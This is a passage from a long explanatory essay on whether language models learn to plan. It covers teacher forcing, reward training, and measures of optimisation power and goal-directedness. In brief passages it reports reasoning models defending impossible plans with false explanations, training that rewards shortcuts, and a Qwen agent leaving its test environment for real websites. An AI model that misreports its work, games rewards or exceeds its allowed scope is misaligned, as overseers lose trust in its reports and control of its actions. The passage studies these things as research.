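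Teacherless training replaces the correct earlier tokens with identical placeholders, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph. In most cases this was too hard for the models to fit even the training examples. On some easier graphs, they fit the training examples and also solved new puzzles. They learned the tokens near the goal first, which suggests that they had found the backward method. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that teacherless training didn't work consistently, but treats it as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

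The more reliable fix was to train the model to write the path backwards, from goal to start. Each step then needs only a simple lookup, and even networks without pretraining learned to solve the puzzle. But reversal removes the need for foresight, so it helps only when someone already knows that the problem is easy to solve backwards.

These experiments don't show that a next-token predictor can't represent planning. The probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities,

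p(r₁, …, r_L) = p(r₁) · p(r₂ | r₁) · … · p(r_L | r₁, …, r_{L−1}),

so a good enough predictor could produce any plan. The difficulty lies in learning the first factor from text that gives only the finished answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work in which hard multi-step tasks become learnable when the training text includes the intermediate steps. If the text traced 61 back to 8 and then 25 before giving the path, the first choice would be easy. Human text sometimes includes such working and sometimes, like the dispatcher's published schedule, leaves it out. The puzzle therefore shows that prediction can fail to teach planning, but not how often this happens in ordinary pretraining.

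Supervised fine-tuning also uses teacher forcing, so it can have the same problem. Reward training avoids this particular shortcut because the model continues from its own tokens and is scored on the result.

### How reasoning models changed the argument

Kambhampati's position has moved since 2024. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) call OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 a clear step up, because the models solved nearly all of the standard block-stacking problems and made the first real progress on the obfuscated ones. The models still failed on larger problems, and when a problem had no solution, they gave impossible plans and defended them with false explanations. The paper therefore describes them as "better generators", whose guesses are more often correct, and still recommends an outside check on their plans. o1 did better inside the LLM-Modulo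 loop than alone.

Kambhampati and colleagues say the improvement comes from moving the checker's work into training. After many rounds of reward training, the model can often produce at once an answer that the loop would have needed several attempts to find. They call this compiling reasoning into retrieval, which is close to saying that the model amortises the loop's search. On this account, performance should fall on problems larger than those in training until developers train on larger ones too. It does fall when models multiply longer numbers. Kambhampati and colleagues still consider it unsettled whether reasoning models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

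They also deny that R1 adapts its computation to the problem. It produces each token of its working just as an ordinary model would, and earlier chatbots also gave longer answers to some questions than to others. This isn't decisive. A computer running a search program also executes every instruction in the same way, and whether it is searching depends on what the whole sequence does. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitated reasoning can be a form of reasoning. That seems right for at least some planning. If a model imitates someone who tries a route, finds it blocked and tries another, and its answer depends on those steps, it has carried out a small search.

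Kambhampati's September 2025 talk, *(How) Do LLMs Reason?*, left open whether reasoning models are a resource-intensive way of building a checker's verdicts into a generator or the start of general-purpose systems that combine quick recall with deliberate thought. This position is softer than the flat claim that language models can't plan.

He remains sceptical about the written working, which he calls "mumblings". According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), his laboratory found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't reduce its performance on a formal reasoning task. Even a model trained only on correct working sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. Sensible-looking steps are therefore weak evidence that a model searched. But these results don't rule out search, since the network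 could do the useful computation internally while writing text that means something else.

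## The view that planning comes from training on outcomes

Someone can accept most of the case against text prediction and still expect language models to plan, because developers now also train models with rewards. On this view, pretraining gives a model its knowledge of trucks, fuel and loading rules, and many of the steps people use when they reason. Reward training then selects the ways of using that knowledge that reach the goal.

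Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) write in *The Hot Mess of AI* that, before reinforcement learning, language models are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system is anything whose next state follows from its current one by a fixed rule, possibly with some randomness. The weather, for example, changes daily without aiming at any outcome, and a pretrained model extends a text in a similar way. Only a vanishingly small share of possible dynamical systems reliably move toward the best value of one fixed objective, so Hägele and colleagues don't expect AI systems to act as optimizers without considerable effort.

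Networks that predict English well are also a tiny share of possible networks, yet pretraining finds them. The argument shows only that optimising behaviour needs a training signal that favours it. Defenders of the prediction view think human text already provides that signal, so the dispute is about what each kind of training rewards.

### Other people's text and the model's own choices

Pretraining takes a text x that somebody else wrote and lowers the sum of the model's losses on its tokens:

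−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Reward training works on an output y that the model wrote itself. If its score is R(y), the usual method, called policy gradient, moves the weights in the direction

(R(y) − b) · ∇ log p(y).

Here ∇ log p(y) is the direction that makes y more likely, and b is a baseline, such as the average score of several attempts at the same problem. Training makes attempts that score above the baseline more likely and the rest less likely.

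Suppose 80% of the dispatchers in the training text fetch the nearest package first, which gets everything delivered 10% of the time. The other 20% start with the two northern packages, which works 90% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the two openings those same probabilities, so its own plans succeed 26% of the time. In reward training, the northern opening scores 0.64 above that average and the nearest-package opening 0.16 below it. Repeated updates therefore shift the model toward the northern opening until it succeeds about 90% of the time, even though most dispatchers in its training text fetch the nearest package first.

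Researchers call this on-policy training because the data come from the model's current policy, its present way of choosing actions. It has two advantages for learning to plan. First, a shortage of fuel on the last trip lowers the score of the whole attempt, including the first move, so easy later predictions can't make up for a bad opening, as they could in the path-star puzzle. Second, the model reaches the situations that its own mistakes lead to, and is rewarded for any recovery that works. However, a failed attempt lowers the probability of its sensible steps along with the bad one, and only averaging over many attempts separates them.

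On the outcome-training view, the training score has to depend on whether the plan worked. Scoring whole outputs does not ensure this. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as forms of imitation, and investigates extracting rewards from example text so that training can optimise whole sequences. A model trained this way still learns to resemble its examples.

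### A small amount of well-aimed information

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a major shift among developers from scaling up pretraining to using large amounts of reinforcement learning. The shift is surprising because a score carries so little information. If a model writes 200,000 tokens and receives a single pass or fail, that result provides at most one bit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, pretraining on a text of the same length could provide up to 16.6 bits per token, or about 3.3 million bits in total.

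Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, answers that most of the bits from pretraining concern things that don't affect success at the task, such as which of two equivalent words the writer chose, while the single bit from the score concerns exactly what the developers want. Millidge adds that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reward training, and concludes that predicting every token drowns out the useful signal. That explanation is doubtful, because with scores of 0 or 1 and no baseline, the policy-gradient formula also only raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts. The advantage of reward training may come partly from using the failures as well.

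The shortage of bits also explains why reward training needs pretraining. Without it, a system would have to learn language, facts and the rules of delivery from passes and fails alone. Millidge thinks reward training can make only small, though very precise, changes to a model's weights, and only if some attempts already succeed. Ordinary web text contains few examples of an agent working through a long task, so developers add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want. Reward training then has some successes to reinforce. On this account, reward training should help most on tasks like the rewarded ones and have little effect on others, which would fall short of general planning.

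### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect much more. They argue that a model trained to imitate people can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably can't surpass them in many important areas. They also object to a common kind of reward training, in which an expert judges an output before anyone has tried it. An expert who doesn't recognise a good delivery route will mark it down, so the model can't learn it. A "grounded" reward instead measures what happened, such as when the packages arrived. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good after eating it, rather than by approving the recipe.

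Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that practice against a reliable checker can take a system well beyond its human examples, but few tasks have such a checker. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents mastered games with precise rewards but did not go on to solve open-ended problems. They suggest, but do not test, a network that would turn a user's request and measured signals into a reward, so that "improve my fitness" might become a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps.

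They also don't expect rewards alone to be enough. They suggest that an agent could learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and use it to compare plans before acting, which would be direct optimisation. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further than the middle position by using reinforcement learning with no pretraining, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an account by its investor Sequoia Capital.

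In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about what imitation can't do. He starts from feats that would be astronomically unlikely if an AI chose its actions at random, such as building up an innovative company over several years. He thinks that in practice an AI could find the right actions in only two ways, by imitating capable people or by searching for actions that lead to the results it wants. He calls the second consequentialism, and reinforcement learning and planning with a world model produce it.

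Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build new sciences, they would need some rule for deciding which new ideas to keep. He argues that the rule has to depend on results, because errors would compound if the models kept whatever seemed right. One reader objected that perfect imitators of people would invent things as people do. Byrnes replied that a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to create a field that doesn't exist yet. Nobody has run either experiment, and in his reply Byrnes assumes a limit on generalisation that supporters of the prediction view reject.

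The word "consequentialism" can also be used too broadly. *Where do you get your capabilities from?* applies it to evolution and to gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights. In that sense pretraining also selects by results, because it selects for low prediction error. But selection by results needn't create a planner, since evolution has produced plants that survive well without planning. Reward training could similarly produce a better delivery habit without any search. It is a direct reason to expect more optimisation power, but whether the model also plans depends on further conditions, such as the variety of tasks in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model.

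### Optimisation added by the agent loop

Software can also select a model's outputs by their results, without changing the weights. Suppose a delivery takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It completes all ten in a single pass about once in 1,000 attempts. If the software tests each step and allows up to five tries, each step succeeds about 97% of the time and the whole delivery about 73%. The model is unchanged, so the improvement comes from generating several candidates, testing them against the goal and keeping one that passes.

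This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, that the test is reliable and that a failed try does no damage. Retrying won't help a model that makes the same mistake every time. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging repeated answers reduced a model's inconsistency but not its consistent errors. They also note that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again. A coding agent can undo an edit, but the fuel used to drive a truck to the wrong warehouse can't be recovered.

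An agent loop can make even a pure text predictor act purposefully. In a discussion of a later essay, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes gives the example of a pretrained model that continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. If the model can use tools, the same prediction, learned entirely in pretraining, can become an action that serves a goal. Purposeful behaviour in an agent is therefore weak evidence that planning comes from training on outcomes, unless the same loop achieves much less with the model from before reward training.

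### Whether reward training only brings out existing ability

Because reward training needs some successes to start from, critics conclude that it creates no new ability and only makes existing ones more reliable. Byrnes makes a similar argument about current models, although he thinks training on results is the more powerful method in the long run. In an invented example, he measures each method's contribution in bits, counting one bit for each doubling of the success rate. If pretraining raises the chance of completing a task from 10⁻¹⁰⁰, roughly what random output might achieve, to 0.1%, it contributes 322 bits. Reward training that raises it from 0.1% to 90% contributes 10 bits.

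Byrnes accepts that those 10 bits matter a great deal in practice. By default he assumes that pretraining teaches reasoning moves, such as going back a step or questioning an assumption, and that reward training mainly teaches when to make them. He also points out that models' written working is still mostly readable. Because the score usually doesn't depend on readability, he would expect the working to have drifted much further from ordinary language if reward training had transformed the models. A reader replied that mathematicians also write up new insights in familiar words, so readable text is weak evidence of how much the thinking behind it has changed.

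Counting bits doesn't measure importance. Another reader noted that a general learning algorithm can fit into 500 lines of code, while a list of bakery specialities could take up far more space and matter much less. Millidge also notes that a small change to a large model's weights can produce a large change in behaviour. If choosing the right move at the right time is a large part of planning, a small addition could turn knowledge of the moves into planning.

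The claim that a model "already holds" an ability also needs a limit on the number of attempts, because even a randomly initialised network gives every possible plan some tiny probability, and nobody would say that it can plan. Byrnes considers a problem that takes 20 correct steps, where reward training raises the success rate at each step from 10% to 95%. The chance of solving the whole problem rises from 10⁻²⁰ to about 36%, which is a large gain in optimisation power when measured by results. Byrnes would not call this a new route to the solution, because the model could already take every step, and that is fair as a description of the steps. The example does not show whether the trained model searches or has only become more reliable at each step.

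### What the three views predict

If models' abilities come from imitation, Byrnes expects them to do best where people have left plenty of data and concepts to learn from. If their abilities come from reward training, models should do best where software can check the results. Debugging meets both conditions, so success at it fits either explanation.

He also expects training on rewards to make a system persistently pursue a high score by any available means, and imitation to reproduce the range of human behaviour. Hägele and colleagues doubt that training will easily make a system pursue one objective consistently. Supporters of each view differ among themselves, so the table gives tendencies.

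| Question | Better prediction brings planning | Prediction yields imitation | Planning comes from training on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models plan internally? | Yes, even before reward training, and more as prediction improves | Little or no search; on the simulator account, perhaps some planning on behalf of a character | Little before reward training; more afterwards, if the rewarded tasks are too varied for fixed habits |
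| Does skill transfer to unfamiliar problems? | Yes, increasingly with scale, even when the names are unfamiliar | Poorly, once a problem no longer resembles the training text | Best on problems like the rewarded ones; uncertain where nobody can check results |
| Where do the gains come from? | Mainly scale; reward training makes an existing ability more reliable | Wider coverage of the training text, outside checks, and reward training that stores the results of such checks | Mainly reward training, starting from a pretrained model that sometimes succeeds |
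| How consistently do models pursue goals? | More consistently with scale when the context makes the goal clear; prediction alone gives no fixed goal | Inconsistently, because the goal changes with the prompt and the character | More consistently after reward training, including toward shortcuts that earned a high score |

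## Measuring optimisation in bits

The three views disagree about which kind of training adds optimisation power and how much it adds. They would be easier to test if optimisation power had a unit, and Yudkowsky proposed bits in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

### The chance of doing as well by default

Suppose a delivery can end in eight ways, ranked from worst to best, and all eight are equally likely if nobody interferes. A dispatcher steps in and gets the second-best result. Two of the eight outcomes are at least this good, so the default probability of doing this well is 1/4. The optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability:

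OP(x) = −log₂ P(outcome at least as good as x, by default) = −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits.

The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each further bit halves the probability of doing at least as well by default, so 10 bits mean about one chance in a thousand and 20 bits about one in a million. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable for very small probabilities. Yudkowsky notes that someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

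*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, takes the default distribution to be our beliefs about what happens if the system does nothing or takes some default action. The discussion under it uses the example of a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, the room has one chance in 2,048 of ending up tidy, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. Some readers objected that the score depends on what the observer knows, since someone with complete information would have known the robot was going to tidy the room. The reply was that the bits measure the difference between the room with the robot and the room without it, and learning more about the robot doesn't shrink that difference. Someone who doubts claims about what would have happened can make the same mess twice and add the robot only once. This requires a situation that can be repeated, so the default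 probability of a one-off event remains a judgement.

An action with uncertain results gets the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

OP(a) = Σₓ pₐ(x) · OP(x).

If the dispatcher's action leads to the best and second-best results half the time each, it scores an average of 2.5 bits. Using the average creates two problems. Doing nothing still scores about 1.09 bits, because it leaves all eight outcomes equally likely. A gamble can also outscore a safe choice that is worth more. Suppose the package is equally likely by default to be lost, late or on time, and these results are worth 0, 3 and 4 to the customer. Guaranteeing late delivery is worth 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between losing the package and delivering it on time is worth 2 on average but scores 0.79 bits.

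Yudkowsky suggested measuring plans instead by how improbably high their expected value is among all possible plans. That would rank the certain late delivery above the coin toss, but it requires numerical values for the outcomes and a distribution over plans.

### Adding the size of the gain

These numerical values are called utilities, and their scale and zero point are arbitrary. Doubling the utilities 0, 3 and 4 and adding 10 gives 10, 16 and 18, which describe the same preferences. A measure of optimisation that gives different results for the two sets would partly reflect an arbitrary choice.

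*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to avoid this by measuring every utility from the worst outcome, then taking the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For the on-time delivery, that share is 4/7, or 0.81 bits, on either scale. But suppose we add a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000,000 and no chance of happening. The three original outcomes now lie about a million above the worst, so each supplies about a third of the total, and the score rises to 1.58 bits. The essay says such additions make the score arbitrarily low, but under its own definition the score moves toward the value that Yudkowsky's measure gives. Either way, an impossible event shouldn't change the measurement.

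John Wentworth's proposal turns utilities into probabilities:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ_y 2^u(y).

A code can describe outcome x in −log₂ q(x) bits, where log₂ q(x) equals the utility u(x) minus a constant. Each extra unit of utility then shortens the description by one bit, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average description length. This equivalence is exact, but it doesn't set a scale for utility, because doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits saved by each improvement. One reader suggested that real systems might have a natural scale, since they favour better actions without always choosing the best one, but that scale would still have to be found.

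A follow-up in August 2023 listed six formal requirements for a measure of how far an action optimises a utility function:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged too.
- The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility at its default level.
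- An action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
- If an agent chooses between two actions at random, its score is the weighted average of theirs.

A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure should be interesting and not weird, meaning it should offer insights beyond expected utility and shouldn't depend on things like impossible catastrophes.

The main result was that any measure meeting the six formal requirements is just expected utility on a standard scale, with the default level set at zero. One example is

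(E_a[u] − E_default[u]) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are fixed reference outcomes. With on time and lost as the references, the certain late delivery scores 0.17 and the coin toss −0.08. Those are sensible numbers, but they contain no information that the utilities didn't already provide. The result isn't quite a proof of impossibility, because the denominator could depend on the default probabilities and utilities in some more interesting way. It is a good reason to doubt that information theory supplies a natural unit for optimising a utility function.

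### Counting only the change that was needed

The same follow-up described a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that gives up the averaging requirement. It starts with the disturbance an action causes, meaning how far it moves the probabilities of outcomes away from their defaults, whatever the goal. A common way to measure this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it as the distance that one distribution has drifted from another, with zero meaning that they are identical:

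D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

If p is the default distribution, Garrabrant's measure is the smallest D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ with at least as much expected utility as the one the agent achieved. Suppose an agent delivers a package but also reroutes every other truck in the city. The measure counts only the much smaller disturbance that would have been enough to deliver the package. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, with a magnitude equal to the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to its default level.

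Suppose the package arrives by noon 25% of the time by default and 90% of the time with the agent, and nothing else matters. Garrabrant's measure gives 1.72 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 1.37 bits, because KL divergence depends on their order. The order matters most for very reliable agents, because as the success rate approaches 100%, Garrabrant's measure grows without limit while the swapped version approaches 2 bits. Yudkowsky's formula also gives 2 bits for a success that has a 25% chance by default.

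Researchers who train language models often use the swapped version, with the model before reward training as the default. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) measures optimisation by the KL divergence between the initial model and the trained one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) treats a limit on this divergence as an information budget. The best model within the budget gives each reply its initial probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the reward, and the budget determines λ.

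A simpler method is to generate n replies and keep the one with the highest reward. The usual formula for its divergence from the initial model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The result is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), the chosen reply beats a single reply from the initial model with probability n/(n + 1). With 16 replies, the divergence is 1.84 nats and the chosen reply wins 94% of the time. The best possible method with the same divergence would win less than one percentage point more often.

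*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can be badly wrong when a model has few possible replies. With two equally likely replies, choosing between them can't produce a divergence above 0.69 nats (one bit), but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

These numbers also measure changes in text rather than their effects on the world. A model that learns a new tone of voice moves far from its starting point without affecting any delivery, while changing one word in an order can send the truck to another city. Garrabrant's minimum would exclude the change of tone, but only if researchers knew which texts led to which outcomes.

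### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses similar mathematics to measure a different quantity, goal-directedness. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it has a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

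In their main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. To predict what it will do if it wants the cheese, they consider agents of every level of competence, from random to perfect. At each level they assume as little as possible, which means taking the most random behaviour that obtains the cheese that often. For a single decision, such an agent chooses action d in situation s with probability

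π_β(d | s) ∝ exp( β · E[u | d, s] ),

where β is 0 for random choice and grows as the agent favours better actions more strongly. MEG uses the β that predicts the observed behaviour best:

MEG = max_β E[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/k) ],

where k is the number of available actions. If there are several decisions, their terms add up.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives its actual choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. MEG is also 0 for any goal that the mouse's choices can't affect. Doubling the utilities doesn't change MEG, because the fitted β halves. Fitting β to behaviour therefore supplies the scale that Wentworth's proposal lacked.

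MEG and optimisation power can differ widely. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese never gets any, but it also scores 0.69 on MEG because the cheese's location perfectly predicts its movements. Someone who wins a one-in-a-million lottery with random numbers gets about 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, but the choice of numbers doesn't suggest a goal. Neither measure distinguishes a system that is unwilling to do something from one that is unable to, which is why Everitt and colleagues adjust for a model's measured capabilities.

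MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world with wind and a cliff, where an agent had to reach a target. When they enlarged the target, the MEG of the best policies fell, because more policies did well and success was therefore weaker evidence of a goal. When they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the agents' behaviour, MEG stayed high. The agents always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal covering only those squares fitted their behaviour better than the whole target did.

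Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One problem they raise is how finely to specify a goal, since winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin may require much the same play. In another, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so seeking the black hole looks the same as wandering at random. In a third, two mice compete for cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

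The black hole example is a weak objection to MEG, because the mouse's behaviour there gives no evidence about its goal. MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence and warn that a low score doesn't rule out a goal. The competing mice example is a stronger objection to using MEG on language models, because users react to what the models write. But Rajcic and Søgaard's general conclusion seems too strong. A MEG score depends on the goal and variables that researchers choose, but others can check the result once the researchers state those choices.

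### Small transformers that steer a sequence

In spring 2024, an independent researcher measured optimisation in transformers with between 18,000 and 402,000 weights, tiny for language models. Pretraining taught them to predict each number in a sequence from the previous 20. A fixed rule determined each number from the 16 before it, except that 2% of the time the number was random. The numbers alternated between two ranges, 0 to 7 and 8 to 15.

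In reward training, the model wrote every second number and the rule supplied the others. An attempt succeeded if the rule's number was 0, 2, 4 or 6, so the model had to choose a number for its effect on the one that followed. The researcher also trained models on a harder version, where two of the eight possible numbers counted as success, and an easier one, where six did. Training reinforced only the successful attempts, because including the failures made the models worse at every task. All the models beat chance, and larger ones succeeded more often.

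The measure of optimisation used entropy, which describes how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is 0 if one outcome is certain and ln 8, or 2.08 nats, if eight are equally likely. The calculation had three steps:

1. Let the model respond to each of many sequences, and find the entropy of the numbers that follow.
2. Take the model's response to one sequence, insert it into all the others, and find the entropy again. Repeat this with responses from other sequences and average the results.
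3. Subtract the entropy with the model's own responses from the entropy with the inserted ones.

The difference grew with model size. It reflects only how a model adapts to its circumstances, since a model that always wrote the same number would score 0 even if that number usually worked. The calculation also doesn't rank outcomes, so a model that reliably produced the worst result could score as high as one that reliably produced the best.

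To connect this with success, suppose that the inserted responses make all the following numbers equally likely, and that the model doesn't favour some successes over others or some failures over others. If p is the share of outcomes that count as successes and s is the model's success rate, the reduction in entropy is

s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln( (1 − s)/(1 − p) ).

For s = 0.9 and p = 0.25, the formula gives 0.9 × 1.281 + 0.1 × (−2.015), or about 0.95 nats. This equals the 1.37 bits in the delivery example because the formula is the swapped KL divergence for success and failure. Measured optimisation mostly followed the formula, so its growth with model size adds little information beyond the growth in success rate.

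The exceptions are more informative. In a hypothetical example from the study, six of eight numbers count as successes, and a model produces 2, a success, in 85% of attempts and 3, a failure, in the rest. Its success rate implies only 0.03 nats of optimisation, since random choice would succeed 75% of the time. But the measured value would be 1.66 nats, because the model produces only two of the eight possible numbers. The large excess suggests that the model is optimising for something narrower than the reward.

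The researcher looked for such an excess by testing models on tasks they hadn't trained on. Models trained on the two-number target often did well on the four-number task, sometimes better than models of similar size trained for it. Their success rates therefore didn't reveal the mismatch, but it could be detected from their measured optimisation, which was higher than their success on the four-number task implied.

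The study provides limited evidence about scale. Every model received both pretraining and reward training, so the results don't show which type of training benefited from size. The larger models also showed signs of overfitting, or learning the training examples too closely. Some models fell below the theoretical minimum because of measurement error, and probably also because the outcomes were wrongly assumed to be equally likely.

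### Influence without a stated goal

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, remove the goal altogether. Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent's action gives about a later state, beyond what the current state already gives. They estimate the average of

log( P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state) )

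over the agent's attempts at various tasks. If the action makes no difference to what happens later, the average is 0.

Even this is difficult with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a program that counts distinct strings counts them as two. Song and colleagues therefore trained a network to give descriptions of similar states similar numerical representations. When they paraphrased the descriptions in a simple grid game, counting strings gave a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for their method.

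In older models such as GPT-4o, empowerment often rose with performance. In the grid game, it was 0.19 bits for agents that reasoned in writing before acting and 0.01 for agents that didn't. In customer-service tasks for an airline, it rose from 0.59 to 0.74 between the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models. It also rose sharply when an agent entered a valid username and password, so measuring it could help developers notice when an agent has gained access to more of a system.

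In retail customer service, however, the order of the Qwen models reversed. None of them passed more than 7% of the tasks, and the smaller ones invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages. In a web-browsing test, a Qwen model left the test environment for real websites in 40% of its attempts at one group of tasks. This raised its empowerment even though it failed the tasks. Optimisation power therefore differs from influence in that it requires a ranking to separate useful effects from others.

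### What goes wrong with language models

The default distribution causes the most trouble. Suppose only one text of 20 tokens will get the package delivered, and a model writes it. The score depends on what we compare it with:

| Default | Chance of the same result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 bits |
| Four random choices among three legal actions | 1 in 81 | 6.3 bits |
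| A pretrained model that writes this text half the time | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| A regular van that was bringing the package anyway | Certain | 0 bits |

The model does the same thing in every row. Byrnes's figure of 322 bits for pretraining also uses random output as the default, and most of those bits might represent the ability to write a valid sentence. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the default is essentially the whole problem. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and a default that reflects this already contains much of what we wanted to measure.

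The best default depends on the question. To measure the effect of size, researchers can use a smaller model trained in the same way. The pretrained model is the natural default for measuring what reward training adds, but this comparison leaves out any planning ability that pretraining produced. A large divergence from the pretrained model is therefore not evidence against the view that training on prediction produces planning.

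The list of outcomes can also distort the score. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader imagined ranking the ordinary world first and adding endless outcomes in which the laws of physics break. If every outcome counted equally, anything that didn't break those laws would get a very high score. Weighting outcomes by their default probability solves this, since the added ones have almost no chance of happening, but it doesn't settle which outcomes are worth recording. MacDermott and colleagues say we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text. A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt would get the highest possible score, because there is always some utility function that favours exactly that text. Researchers therefore need results outside the text, such as the location of a package, but many requests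 for advice or prose have no result that is easy to record.

Averaging over prompts can hide optimisation when the goal changes with each prompt. Suppose half of a model's users want the package at the depot, the other half want it kept away, and every user gets what they asked for. The package reaches the depot half the time. If it would also do so half the time by default, the formula with s = p = 0.5 gives 0 nats. If success instead means satisfying the user's request, s = 1 and the formula gives 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that take instructions, whose goal-directedness is fully measured only if the goal can depend on the instruction. Even then, the average depends on which requests the researchers include.

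Improbable results can also be easy to produce. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song. Far more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though writing a good song is much harder than the first task, which takes a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we see the short program at once, and that a mind that didn't see it might struggle. He treats impressiveness as a separate, more complicated quantity that depends on what people find obvious.

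A language model's output can score many bits without requiring much planning. Writing "yes" 1,000 times requires none and scores about 16,600 bits against random tokens, while a delivery schedule with interacting choices might require a good deal of planning but score only 6 bits against random legal moves. A high score is therefore not evidence of planning unless the default used for comparison already includes the short routines that could produce the same result.

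## Measuring how far a language model works toward a stated goal

A score in bits shows how unlikely a result was by default, but not whether the model could have done better. An agent that delivers three of its four packages may have reached the limit of its ability, or it may have given up on the fourth too soon. Everitt and colleagues try to tell these cases apart by measuring what a model can do and then working out how much of that ability it used.

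### Comparing a model with its own abilities

Their score for goal-directedness compares average returns, where a return is the total reward an agent collects in a task:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_attainable − R_random).

R_actual is what the model achieved, R_random is what an agent acting at random would achieve, and R_attainable is the best any agent with the model's abilities could achieve.

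Suppose a model must choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest tower it can. Random choice gives 15 cm on average, and the model measures blocks well enough to reach 18 cm. If its tower is 17 cm tall, it scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or two thirds. Another model measures so poorly that it could expect only 16.5 cm, and it builds a tower of that height. It scores 1, which means it used its abilities fully, even though its tower is shorter. A score of 0 means a model did no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities. The score becomes unstable when ability makes little difference to the result. If the model could reach only 15.5 cm, half a centimetre of luck would change its score by 1.

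Finding R_attainable requires tasks with parts that the researchers can test separately. They used a text version of building blocks, in which the model types commands to measure or stack a block and reads the result. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, and a measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. A single reading of a 9 cm block is therefore off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine readings by about 0.3 cm. The researchers tell the model in its instructions that repeated measurements help.

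In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes full use of this skill:

1. Take a set of blocks from the tower-building task.
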